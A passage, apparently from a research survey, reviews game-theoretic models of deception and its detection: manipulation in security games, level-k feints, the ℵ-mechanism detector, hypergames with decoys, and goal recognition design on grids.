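Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, consider an attacker who can't be sure what the defender will learn. Park rangers, for instance, never find all the snares that poachers set. The defender's estimate may fall anywhere within a margin δ of the λ that the attacker imitates, and the attacker prepares for the worst case. In their simulations, deceiving an unsuspecting defender raised the attacker's payoff by 61% when the attacker knew exactly what the defender would learn. A margin of 0.25 reduced the deceptive attacker's payoff by only 4%.

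They also proved that the defender's best rule needs at most two strategies. The defender chooses a value λ* it wants the attacker to imitate. It plays a strategy suited to λ* if its estimate is at most λ* + δ, and otherwise plays the strategy that gives the most careful attacker the least utility.

In the three-target example, λ* is 0. If the attacker seems to choose at random, the defender always guards target 2, and the attacker's average payoff is 1.0. If the attacker seems more careful, the defender spreads its guard over all three targets, and the attacker's payoff is at most 0.33. The attacker therefore prefers to act at random, which also suits the defender. Here the rule rewards the attacker for keeping up a pretence that does the defender little harm, but doesn't make the attacker honest.

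If the attacker can imitate every level of rationality, this rule gives the defender at least as much as it would get against an honest, fully rational attacker. It is also fast to compute, taking 13 seconds for 100 targets. However, it relies on the attacker to keep pretending. In the three-target example, an attacker who stopped pretending once the defender had settled on guarding target 2 could always attack target 3 and get 3 instead of 1. The threat can also harm the defender when the attacker really is careful and isn't trying to deceive anyone, because such an attacker will trigger the second strategy, which the defender chose to hurt the attacker and not to protect itself.

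### Recovering the truth from false data

An attacker who manipulates the data during learning may well stop deceiving afterwards. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) models this case. Most attackers in the game are careless to the same unknown degree and don't try to deceive. One rational attacker adds misleading attacks to the record, waits for the defender to estimate a single λ from all the data, and then attacks the best target.

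The defender first finds a range for the other attackers' true λ. For any true λ, it can calculate which false attacks the rational attacker would add and what estimate would result. This estimate never falls as the true λ rises, so a binary search can find the lowest and highest true values that fit the defender's actual estimate. The same kind of inversion exposes a fixed deceptive route. Because the record may contain few attacks, the defender repeats the search with different simulated samples and keeps a range that covers all the results.

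The defender then chooses the coverage that performs best under the worst-case λ in that range, while also allowing for one rational attacker. In simulations, the defender's payoff fell steeply as the share of false attacks rose if the defender ignored the manipulation. The payoff fell much more gradually with the countermeasure, and the deceptive attacker gained substantially less.

The method makes strong assumptions. The defender has to know the attackers' payoffs and the share of attacks that are false. The inversion also assumes that the deceiver expects the defender to be unsuspecting. A deceiver who expected the inversion would add different attacks.

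### Hidden preferences and hidden destinations

In these security games, the attacker hides how much it values each target, or how carefully it chooses. It has no fixed goal to hide because it chooses its target after seeing the defender's coverage, whereas an agent in goal recognition already has a destination when it sets out. The defender learns from completed attacks and uses what it learns against later ones. The attacker therefore has to keep up a false preference over many attacks, while a decoy route only has to work until the agent arrives.

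Commitment can nevertheless help an observer infer a destination. In the earlier feint game, the agent loses 1 if the observer guesses its goal and 0.2 if it feints. Suppose the observer gains only from guessing correctly, not from the agent's wasted fuel, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Without commitment, the observer is right half the time. If it commits to trusting the agent's heading on a randomly chosen 59% of trips and guessing the other goal on the rest, the agent loses 0.59 on average by going directly and 0.2 + 0.41 = 0.61 by feinting. The agent therefore always goes directly, and the observer is right 59% of the time.

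Commitment works only if the observer sticks to it. Once every heading is honest, the observer would do better by trusting all of them, but an agent that expected this would start to feint. The observer therefore needs a way to bind itself, such as a published procedure that the agent can check.

Many models of deceptive paths are zero-sum, so the observer gains nothing by committing to a response in advance. For example, the defender in the model by Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues could announce its progress rule without losing anything.

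In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader anticipates the follower's response and commits to actions that will make that response informative. The leader then uses the follower's trajectory to estimate a hidden parameter that represents the follower's intent. A defender might use this to judge the intentions of a possibly hostile vehicle from its movements. The follower can protect its secret by keeping its response partly random. The model is closer to goal recognition than the security games are, but the leader estimates a parameter of the follower's behaviour instead of choosing among candidate destinations. The results depend on whether the follower knows what the leader is trying to learn, since only a follower who knows this has a reason to mislead.

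## What happens when each side reasons only a few steps ahead?

In equilibrium, each side's expectations about the other are correct. Players can learn such expectations by playing the same game many times, but in a first encounter they must reason their way to them. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, summarises experiments in which people facing an unfamiliar game mostly avoided this reasoning. Instead, they started with a simple guess about what the other player would do, then worked out a few replies and counter-replies.

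Level-k models describe this behaviour. Level 0 is the simple starting guess about how people play. In games where one player sends the other a message, Crawford assumes that a level-0 sender is honest and a level-0 receiver is trusting, because people seem to consider what a message literally means before they ask why someone sent it. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 acts rationally given its beliefs, and any mistake it makes comes from assuming that its opponent reasons exactly one step less than it does.

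### The levels on the feint example

In the earlier feint game, the agent loses 1 if the observer guesses its goal and 0.2 for feinting. The level-0 agent goes directly to its goal, and the level-0 observer trusts the agent's heading. The higher levels follow from these.

| Level | Agent | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes directly | Trusts the heading |
| 1 | Feints | Trusts the heading |
| 2 | Feints | Inverts the heading |
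| 3 | Goes directly | Inverts the heading |
| 4 | Goes directly | Trusts the heading |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the pattern repeats every four levels. However far the players reason, they never reach the equilibrium, in which the agent feints half the time and the observer trusts 60% of headings.

Deeper reasoning isn't always better. A level-1 agent fools a level-1 observer by feinting. A level-3 agent expects the observer to guess the goal it isn't heading towards, so it goes directly to its real goal. Against a level-1 observer, which trusts the heading, it loses 1. An agent therefore needs to know how far its opponent reasons. If it doesn't know, its safest choice is to feint half the time, as in equilibrium.

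Crawford illustrates the double bluff with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are meant to scare him away from an undefended road, so he takes the Huarong Road and runs into the ambush. Crawford puts Kongming at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2, which matches the table.

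Cognitive-hierarchy models differ only in that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportion to how common they are. Suppose 20% of players are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. A level-3 agent then expects two thirds of observers to trust its heading. Feinting is the better choice whenever that share is above 60%, so the agent feints instead of trying a double bluff. If all levels were equally common, each level would respond to the average behaviour of the levels below it. This is the same calculation as fictitious play, so with enough levels the overall frequencies would approach equilibrium.

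Some of the evidence for these models comes from an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford describes. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver wanted to choose the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver's choice to be higher than that by a fixed amount. When that amount was 2, equilibrium theory predicted that reports would carry no information and that receivers would ignore them. But senders' reports, though exaggerated, still rose with the true number, and receivers believed them more than they should have. Many choices matched levels 1 to 3. A level-1 sender adds 2 to the true number and a level-1 receiver subtracts 2 from the report, while level-2 players add and subtract 4, as far as the scale allows. The two players' interests partly coincided, so the experiment is weaker evidence about outright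 enemies.

### How a rational observer can lose to a feint

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set up a fake army near Dover, with inflatable tanks, to suggest that they would invade at Calais. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, uses this example to ask why an enemy would pay attention to a message that is so easy to fake. If messages cost nothing and the game is zero-sum, no equilibrium has an informative message, because the receiver would use the information to hurt the sender, who would do better to send something uninformative. If the Allies expected a feint to work, it is also puzzling that they didn't feint at Normandy and invade at Calais, which was the better place to land if it was undefended.

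Crawford's model has two kinds of player. *Mortal* players follow a level-k rule. *Sophisticated* players know how common each rule is and choose the best response to the whole population, including other sophisticated players.

A simplified version shows how these players interact. An attack on an undefended Calais is worth 1.2 to the sender, an attack on an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and an attack on a defended target is worth 0. Both sides have the same mix of players:

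- Half the senders are mortals at levels 1 and 2, who expect the receiver to believe them. They announce Normandy and attack Calais. Half the receivers do believe what they hear.
- Another 30% of senders are mortals at levels 3 and 4, who expect the receiver to invert the message. They announce Calais and attack Calais. The same share of receivers do invert it.
- The remaining 20% on each side are sophisticated.

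All the mortal senders attack Calais, the larger prize, because each expects to win. A sophisticated receiver that hears "Normandy" should therefore defend Calais. It should also defend Calais if it hears "Calais", because although the sender may be a sophisticated one who will attack Normandy, truthful mortals outnumber such senders 30 to 20.

A sophisticated sender can work this out. Its average gains are as follows.

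| Announces | Attacks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | 0.70 |
| Normandy | Calais | 0.60 |
| Normandy | Normandy | 0.50 |
| Calais | Calais | 0.36 |

The best plan is the one the Allies used. It works against receivers who believe the message and also against sophisticated receivers, who have correct beliefs but don't defend Normandy because doing so would lose them more on average. A rational observer can therefore lose to a feint even when its beliefs are correct.

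The result depends on the proportion of sophisticated players and the value of the prizes. If sophisticated senders outnumbered the mortals who honestly announce Calais by more than 1.2 to 1, a sophisticated receiver who heard "Calais" would do better to defend Normandy. Crawford shows that when sophisticated players are common enough, they randomise, and the outcome is the same as if no one could send messages. He also argues that sophisticated senders never go for the larger prize in any sensible equilibrium, but in this simplified version they would if Calais were worth more than 1.4.

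Landi and Colucci (2006), in *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games*, study a similar model in which many receivers decide by majority vote. They find that every equilibrium without randomisation is consistent with the sender successfully misleading the voters. Their example is Osama bin Laden's message on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election.

### Feints between rational players

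A feint can also work when everyone is fully rational, provided the attacker has to give something up to make it. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker that divides its forces between two locations, one of which usually matters more to it. The defender receives a report of which location is getting the larger force, which may be wrong, and then divides its own forces. If the attacker puts everything in one place, the report is always correct, so the attacker has to divert some of its forces to keep the defender unsure.

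Unlike the messages in Crawford's model, these reports always deserve some attention when feints use up forces. If the defender ignored them, the attacker would stop feinting, the reports would become accurate, and the defender should then act on them. For the same reason, the observer in the feint game trusts more than half of all headings.

The attacker's best strategy depends on how easily it can distort the report. Suppose only one location matters, and diverting 10% of the forces makes the report correct only 60% of the time. A defender who sends everything to the reported location then has an average of 0.6 of its forces at the location that matters, while the attacker has 0.9 there, an advantage of 0.3. Hendricks and McAfee call such a report noisy. When the report is noisy, the attacker always feints with the same share of its forces, and that share is less than half.

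If the report is more revealing, a small feint doesn't change it much. A large feint that the attacker used every time wouldn't work either, because the defender would invert the report. The attacker therefore randomises between no feint and one that uses more than half its forces. Suppose the best large feint leaves 40% of the forces at the real target, and the report then points there only 10% of the time. The defender has to make the attacker's two options equally good, which it does by sending a share

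y = 1/2 + (1 − 0.4) / (2 × (1 − 0.1)) = 5/6

of its forces to the reported location. Without a feint, the attacker's advantage at the real target is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. With one, the defender has on average 0.1 × 5/6 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 7/30 of its forces there, and the attacker's advantage is 2/5 − 7/30 = 1/6 again.

More accurate reports can help the attacker. Once reports are revealing, further accuracy lets the attacker produce a false report by diverting fewer forces. In the limit, a bare majority at the decoy is enough, and the attacker's advantage rises to 1/4. The attacker would still prefer to move unseen, because its advantage would be 1/2 if the reports were pure noise. Its advantage is lowest, at 0, between these extremes, when the chance that the report points to a location equals the share of forces there.

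Hendricks and McAfee also apply their model to Normandy, which they class as a case of noisy reports. The fake army sent radio messages for the Germans to intercept, double agents passed on false information, and 19 German divisions stayed near Calais after the landings had begun. This is not strong evidence for either model, because both allow a single feint to succeed. Their predictions would differ over a long series of invasions by sophisticated attackers. In Crawford's pure-strategy equilibrium, the same feint would keep working against most defenders, while in Hendricks and McAfee's model, defenders would face misleading reports less than half the time if the reports were noisy.

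### Noticing an opponent who reasons more deeply

A level-k observer can't represent an opponent above its own level. Its list of hypotheses contains only agents that reason less than it does, and to add a deeper one it would have to model an agent that is modelling the observer itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, describe a way for such an observer to notice that it is being exploited without having to understand how. (An IPOMDP is a standard model of agents that plan under uncertainty about each other's beliefs.)

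Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a buyer who faked interest in an item it didn't want. A seller who took this choice at face value formed a false belief about the buyer's tastes and offered a lower price on the item the buyer really wanted. The buyer was using exaggeration, as in the map-based tasks, but in a shopping setting. To doubt the choice, the seller would have to consider that the buyer might have planned it with the seller's beliefs in mind.

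In the main experiment of the 2024 paper, a simulated sender and receiver played an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender offered the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejected the offer, both got nothing. The receiver considered two kinds of sender:

- A *threshold* sender starts with very low offers and raises them after each rejection, until it reaches its limit. The receiver should reject low offers from this sender.
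- A *random* sender makes every possible offer with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The receiver should accept anything from this sender.

The deceiver was a threshold sender that could simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opened with a fairly high offer. A simple threshold sender would hardly ever do this, so the receiver concluded that the sender was random. The deceiver then cut its offers sharply, and the receiver kept accepting them. Depending on its threshold, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

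The receiver applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. With 11 possible offers, a random sender makes any particular series of 12 offers with probability (1/11)¹², so a long run of low offers is no less likely than any other series. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses the receiver considers, and the alternatives to a random sender fitted the opening offer much worse.

Alon and colleagues add a detector, called the ℵ-mechanism (pronounced "aleph"), which tests each hypothesis separately. After every round, the receiver simulates many games against each type of sender on its list and asks two questions:

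1. Is the pattern of offers typical of this type? One way to check is to compress the series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compare the result with the simulated series. A series of nearly identical offers compresses too well to be random.
2. Is the receiver's total income within the range it would expect from this type?

A type that fails either test stays off the list for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver stops acting on its beliefs and rejects every further offer. The rejections hurt both players, but the deceiver knows how the detector works and can foresee them.

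The rationality measure described earlier is also used to find behaviour that fits no hypothesis, but it detects only inefficiency. The ℵ-mechanism can detect behaviour that is too regular or too harmful to the observer, even if it is efficient. It needs a series of observations, though, so it suits repeated trips better than a single one.

In the simulations, deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make enough generous ones to keep the receiver's income plausible. The gap between the two players' incomes shrank. A deceiver that valued a deal only if it kept more than half the money would try to pass the tests only when they were loose, because stricter tests required offers that weren't worth making. Stricter tests therefore protect the receiver from exploitation, but the receiver earns nothing from a sender that won't deal.

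Rejecting everything works as a threat because both sides have something to lose. For zero-sum games, Alon and colleagues have the observer play its maximin strategy instead. They tested this in a repeated game where only one player knew the payoffs, and reported that it also reduced exploitation. In the feint game, the observer would trust a random 60% of headings, however deeply the agent reasons.

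Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two tests, with 50 simulations of each. Strict settings limited the deceiver but also flagged senders that really were random, which reduced the receiver's income from them. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a false alarm after the fourth round costs the receiver about 4 of the 6 units it could expect from the whole game. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, because a sender who fails once cannot recover. If a random sender had a 5% chance of failing in each round, independently of the others, 46% would fail within 12 rounds. The real tests use overlapping data, so the increase would be smaller.

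The detector also can't identify why a hypothesis failed. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver's model omits only senders who reason more deeply. Outside a simulation, an honest sender with unusual preferences could fail the same tests, and the receiver would punish it as a deceiver.

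## What if deceiver and observer believe they are playing different games?

Level-k players misjudge how far their opponent reasons, but they agree about what each side can do and wants. In many conflicts, the two sides also disagree about their options and goals. For example, a guard may not know about a second way into a building, or the guard's list of candidate goals may leave out the intruder's real one.

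Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to model conflicts in which the players may believe they are playing different games. Each player has a *perceived game*, which is its view of who is playing, what each player can do and how each player ranks the outcomes. A perceived game may leave out something real, such as an opponent's secret action, or include something that doesn't exist, such as a fake target.

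Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a series of levels by how much the players know about the mismatch:

- In a first-level hypergame, the perceived games differ but nobody realises it. Each player takes its own version to be the real game and assumes the other does too.
- In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the other sees a different game.
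- In a third-level hypergame, a player also considers what the other believes about its own view.

The definition extends to any level, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three because people in experiments seldom reason further than that. In a review of 49 studies, they found that practical applications tend to simplify the theory.

### A target missing from the guard's list

Suppose a thief can break into a museum or into a warehouse where the museum stores some paintings. There is one guard. An unguarded theft earns the thief 3 at the museum and 1 at the warehouse, and the guard loses 1 in either case. If the guard is at the place the thief chooses, both get 0. The thief's perceived game is also the real one. It is as follows, with the thief's payoff first.

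| | Guard at museum | Guard at warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief at museum** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Thief at warehouse** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

It has not occurred to the guard that a thief might know about the warehouse, so his perceived game has only one row.

| | Guard at museum | Guard at warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief at museum** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

First suppose that neither player knows about the mismatch. The guard always stays at the museum and expects to lose nothing. The thief plays the equilibrium of the full game, in which he goes to each place half the time and the guard is at the museum three quarters of the time, so he expects to earn 3/4 on average. But the guard is always at the museum, so the thief earns 0 there and 1 at the warehouse, an average of 1/2, and the guard loses the same amount. Both do worse than they expected, although each has made a best response in the game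 he thinks he is playing.

Now suppose the thief finds out that the guard has overlooked the warehouse. He goes there every time.

| Situation | Thief's average gain | Guard's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the full game | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Guard overlooks the warehouse, thief doesn't realise | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guard overlooks the warehouse, thief realises | 1 | 1 |
| Guard has learned of the warehouse, thief thinks he hasn't | 0 | 0 |

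Until the thief learns of the guard's ignorance, it hurts him, because the museum is better guarded than he thinks. The last row is a third-level hypergame, in which the guard waits at the warehouse and catches the thief.

Trencsenyi and colleagues also describe a stricter solution, the hypergame Nash equilibrium, which must be an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. The museum example doesn't have one, because the only equilibrium in the thief's game includes trips to a place that isn't in the guard's game. Sooner or later the guard will see something he thought impossible, which Bennett called strategic surprise. In 1979, Bennett and Malcolm Dando used a hypergame to analyse the fall of France, in which one side also failed to recognise an available action.

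### Deception that never contradicts the victim's beliefs

In the museum example, each side chooses once. For longer encounters, Abhishek Kulkarni, Jie Fu and their colleagues combine hypergames with games on graphs. The game moves from state to state in a network, and in each state one of the two players chooses the next move. In the simplest version, the deceiver wants to reach a particular state and the opponent wants to prevent this. A state is *surely winning* for the deceiver if the deceiver can guarantee reaching the goal from there in a finite number of moves, whatever the opponent does. A program can find these states by working backwards from the goal. It repeatedly adds any state where the deceiver can choose a move into the set found so far, and any state where the opponent chooses but every move leads into the set, until no more states qualify.

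*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The deceiver's real goal is state 5, but the opponent believes it is state 2. If the opponent knew the real goal, the deceiver could be sure of winning only from states 5, 6 and 7. The opponent's false belief makes the deceiver sure of winning from state 4 too. There, the opponent must move to either 3 or 5. It should choose 3, but the deceiver can move from 3 to 2, so the opponent moves to 5 to keep the deceiver away from 2.

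The deceiver also has to avoid arousing suspicion. A move is *subjectively rationalisable* for the opponent if it makes sense in the opponent's perceived game. If a player could win from the current state in that game, only moves that keep it in a winning position make sense. If it is already losing, any move makes sense. In state 3, for example, an agent that wanted to reach state 2 would go straight there, so if the deceiver moved to 4 instead, the opponent would realise that something was wrong.

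Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues calculate an undetected deception in four steps:

1. Solve the real game and the opponent's perceived game separately, to find out who is winning in each state of each game.
2. Build a combined network in which each node records the current state, the deceiver's real progress towards its goal, and its progress as the opponent sees it.
3. Until the deceiver reaches a position that is surely winning in the real game, delete every move, by either player, that makes no sense in the opponent's perceived game.
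4. Work backwards from those real winning positions through the moves that are left.

The deceiver needs to hide its intentions only until it reaches a real winning position, because after that the opponent can't stop it.

The test for suspicion is weak. An opponent that thinks it is winning accepts anything the deceiver does, since all moves make sense for a losing player. It would ignore the spirals and zigzags that lower the rationality measure.

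Progress has to be part of the network because a goal can be more complicated than reaching a place. The researchers write goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In one example from *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues, 2020), an attacker has to reach either of two final states, n or o. But if it passes through state f it must visit n, and if it passes through g it must visit o. Whether reaching n completes the mission depends on the attacker's earlier route. An automaton, a simple machine that changes its internal state after each event, keeps track of what the attacker still has to do.

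### Where to put decoys

A defender can create a mismatch deliberately by changing what an attacker sees. Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, study two kinds of decoy. Both stop any attacker that enters them, but a *trap* looks like an ordinary state and a *fake target* looks like a real target. In a computer network, a trap might be a repaired security flaw that still looks open, and a fake target might be an imitation data server. The defender, who is the deceiver here, knows where the decoys are, while the attacker doesn't know there are any.

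In the main experiment, a cat protects two pieces of cheese from a mouse on a 7 × 7 grid with obstacles. The cat can catch the mouse or lure it into a decoy. A state consists of the two animals' positions and whose turn it is, and there are 4,050 possible states. The mouse always makes a move that reduces the number of steps it needs to guarantee reaching something that looks like cheese. The *value of deception* is the share of states where the mouse could guarantee reaching real cheese without decoys, but where decoys let the cat guarantee stopping it.

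One trap in the best place had a value of 0.28, and adding a second raised it to 0.50. The first trap went right next to a piece of cheese. A trap further away misses every mouse that starts between it and the cheese, while one next to the cheese catches mice from much further back. Fake cheese can also attract a mouse that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues prove that, against an attacker that moves like this mouse, a fake target is always at least as good as a trap in the same place.

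An attacker is harder to fool if it chooses at random among all the moves that keep it in a winning position. It may pass by a fake target that a more direct attacker would enter. Against such an attacker, traps and fake targets are equally effective, and there may be fewer states from which the defender can be sure of stopping it.

The program placed decoys one at a time, taking the best remaining location at each step. For two traps, this required solving 85 hypergames instead of 903, one for each possible pair. The shortcut can miss the best combination. On a random network of 150 states, the first fake target it chose gave a value of 0.75, and a second raised that to 0.79. Another pair would have achieved 0.81, although neither of its members was the best single choice.

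Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues also claim that adding a decoy always increases the value by at least as much as that decoy achieves alone. Their own figures contradict this. On the same network, two of the possible decoys have values of 0.75 and 0.68 alone, so together they would need a value of at least 1.43, but no combination can exceed 1.

### How an observer finds out that its game is wrong

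A single event can show an observer that its perceived game is incomplete. The agent may do something the observer thought was impossible, as when the thief robs the warehouse. It may also make a move the observer knew was possible, but that no rational player would make in the perceived game.

Other mismatches take longer to notice. In the museum example, the thief expects the guard to be at the museum on three nights out of four. Even if he is right, he would find the guard there on ten nights in a row about 6% of the time, so such a run would not prove his perceived game wrong. Some mismatches are never noticed. In a network described in *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020), an attacker can mistake an unimportant machine for its target. If it breaks into that machine and leaves, both sides believe they have succeeded. Sasaki and Kijima,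 in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call a hypergame stable if the players keep their misperceptions after seeing the result of playing it.

*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) gives the observer a rule for revising the game it thinks it is playing. The observer starts with an incomplete list of the agent's actions. When the agent uses an action that isn't on the list, the observer adds it, along with any others it can infer. For example, if the observer thinks the agent can climb one or two stairs at a time and then sees it jump five, it can infer that the agent can also jump three or four.

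The agent knows this rule and can plan when to reveal an action. Kulkarni and Fu describe a game with four states:

- The agent wants to reach state 0. It can get there from state 1, but only by using an action the observer doesn't know about.
- In state 2, the observer chooses whether the game moves to state 1 or state 3.
- From state 3, the agent can return to state 2, using either the secret action or an ordinary one.

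If the agent uses its secret action in state 3, the observer learns about it and from then on always chooses state 3. The agent should therefore use the ordinary action there, so that the observer goes on thinking both of its choices in state 2 are safe. If the observer picks between them with equal probability, the game has a 97% chance of reaching state 1 within five tries. In state 1, the agent uses the secret action for the first time and wins.

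Randomising protected the attacker in the decoy game, but it harms this observer, who has to make the right choice every time. The agent still can't guarantee a win, since the observer might happen to choose state 3 every time. Kulkarni and Fu prove that an agent whose only advantage is a hidden action can never guarantee a win. Learning about more of the agent's actions can make the observer's moves look more dangerous but never safer. A move that is safe in the real game therefore also looks safe to an observer who knows less, and the observer might choose it. As a precaution, when several moves look equally safe, the observer can choose the one that would remain safe if the agent could do more than expected.

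The revision rule also has a weakness. In the four-state game, the observer adds the action it has just seen and then treats its list as complete, without considering why the agent had hidden that action or what else it might be hiding. The models in which the victim is wrong about the goals or unaware of decoys don't cover how it would behave after discovering the deception. The victim could fall back on a maximin strategy, as Alon and colleagues' observer does in zero-sum games when no hypothesis fits.

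### Would a Bayesian game do as well?

In a Bayesian game, an observer may be very unsure which situation it is in, but the real situation normally has a positive prior probability.

Suppose the guard thinks there is a 1% chance that the thief knows about the warehouse. He still stays at the museum, and a thief who knows about the warehouse still goes there. The outcome on the first night is therefore the same as in the second-level hypergame.

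The difference appears when the guard receives evidence. Suppose he finds tyre tracks outside the warehouse, which are 20 times as likely if the thief knows about it as if he doesn't. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the thief knows from 1% to 17%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80%, and the guard should now move to the warehouse, provided the thief doesn't know about the clues. If the guard had started at zero, no number of clues would have raised the probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence. Even the theft itself wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event with a probability of zero, so the guard would need some other way to revise his beliefs.

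Some theorists doubt that hypergames need a separate theory. Sasaki and Kijima (2012) show in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game, and that some equilibrium concepts in the two frameworks correspond. In the Bayesian version of the museum example, one type of thief knows about the warehouse and another doesn't. The guard is certain that he faces the type who doesn't, and the real thief is certain that he faces a guard who believes this.

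Kulkarni and Fu reply that Bayesian games usually require the set of possible types to be common knowledge. The rewritten game doesn't meet this requirement, because the guard has never thought of the type of thief he is facing, even though an outside analyst can list every type. The two players also can't share a prior that gives the real situation a positive probability, because the guard rules it out. Kulkarni and Fu add that hypergames take less computation. The analyst solves only a few perceived games, whereas a Bayesian equilibrium requires best responses for all the beliefs the players might reach.

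The choice between a hypergame and a Bayesian game is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. A hypergame more directly describes someone who doesn't know what they are missing, but it doesn't explain how that person would think of the missing possibility. Kulkarni and Fu had to add their revision rule separately, and an analyst could add a similar rule to a Bayesian game.

An observer that suspects its list of goals is incomplete could reserve some probability, say 5%, for "some other goal". To update that figure, it would need to know how likely the observed behaviour is if the agent has a goal that isn't on the list. The cost-based formula can't provide this likelihood, because it needs each goal's location to calculate the cost of reaching it.

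## Can the environment be changed so that goals are harder to hide?

In the decoy games, the defender changes what the attacker believes about the map. An observer who controls the environment can also change the map itself, for example by putting up barriers or installing cameras, so that agents have fewer ways to hide their goals. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced this problem with the example of recognising early whether airport passengers are heading for domestic or international flights. The observer makes all the changes before any agent arrives.

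### How long can a goal stay hidden?

Keren and colleagues measure an environment by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the most steps an agent can take before its behaviour must reveal its goal. In the original version, the observer sees every move and agents always take an optimal path. A path is non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal path to each of two or more candidate goals, and worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such path.

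On the small grid from the earlier examples, with goals in the top corners, an agent can go straight up the middle for four moves, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the designer blocks the first upward move, the agent has to start by going left or right, and no shortest path to one corner starts with a move towards the other. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and both corners are still 7 moves away. The airport example works the same way, with one barrier reducing the figure from 4 to 0.

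In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent can hide its goal for the whole journey. Their grid has rows A to E from top to bottom and columns 1 to 5. The agent starts at E3, and the candidate goals are B1, A5 and C5. Every shortest path to C5 takes four moves and is also the beginning of a shortest path to A5, because an agent can carry on upwards from C5. Ang and colleagues block three moves:

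- up from C5, so that the shortest paths to A5 no longer pass through C5;
- right from C4, so that agents bound for C5 have to turn off in a lower row;
- up from E3, so that agents bound for B1 have to start by moving left.

Now at most two moves are ambiguous, right to E4 and then up to D4. From there, agents bound for A5 go up and agents bound for C5 go right. Each goal is as far away as before. Leaving out any of the three blocks would allow an ambiguous path of three or four moves.

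### Finding the moves to block

Listing every optimal path takes too long on large problems, so Keren and colleagues use an ordinary planner to move two imaginary agents, each with a different goal. They start together, may separate once, and get a small discount for every move they make together. The best plan therefore keeps them together for as long as possible, and the number of shared moves is the worst-case distinctiveness for those two goals. With more than two goals, Keren and colleagues repeat this for every pair and take the highest number.

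The discount has to be too small to justify a detour. On the small grid, two agents who each need 7 moves have a total cost of 14 without a discount. If each shared move saves 0.1, going up the middle together reduces the total to 13.6. If each agent made two extra moves to share more of the route, the pair would save another 0.2 in discounts but add 4 to the total cost.

The designer aims to minimise the worst-case distinctiveness first and the number of blocked moves second, without raising the optimal cost of any goal. Only moves on the two paths the planner has just found are worth blocking, because any other block would leave those paths and their ambiguity in place. The program tries blocking each of these moves, finds the new worst pair of paths, and repeats the process.

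In tests with a 30-minute limit per problem, this search lowered the worst-case distinctiveness in 47% of problems on one kind of grid, 21% on another, 14% in parcel logistics and 9% in word spelling. The average improvement was more than three steps on the grids and in logistics, and one step in word spelling. Most of the searches finished within the limit, so in many of these environments no set of blocks could help without making some goal take more steps to reach.

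When a design does succeed, even an agent that deliberately chooses the most ambiguous optimal path can't keep its goal ambiguous for longer than the worst-case distinctiveness. This guarantee doesn't cover agents willing to take a longer path.

### Agents that can afford a detour

*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) gives agents a budget of extra moves. A path to a goal is legal if it exceeds the shortest path to that goal by no more than the budget. The worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest opening sequence of moves shared by legal paths to two different goals. In the special case of bounded deception, only agents heading for one sensitive goal have a budget, and they use it to follow a shortest path to another goal for as long as they can.

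The table gives the worst-case distinctiveness of the small grid for different budgets, with and without the barrier above the start. In the bounded deception columns, the right-hand corner is the sensitive goal.

| Extra moves allowed | Bounded deception, no barrier | Bounded deception, barrier | All agents have a budget, no barrier | All agents have a budget, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
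| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With four extra moves, an agent heading for the right corner can go two squares left and four up before turning around, as in the first deceptive route in this report. The barrier doesn't affect those six moves, which are also an efficient way to start toward the left corner. Keren and colleagues note that the barrier in their own example also works only if the budget is below 2.

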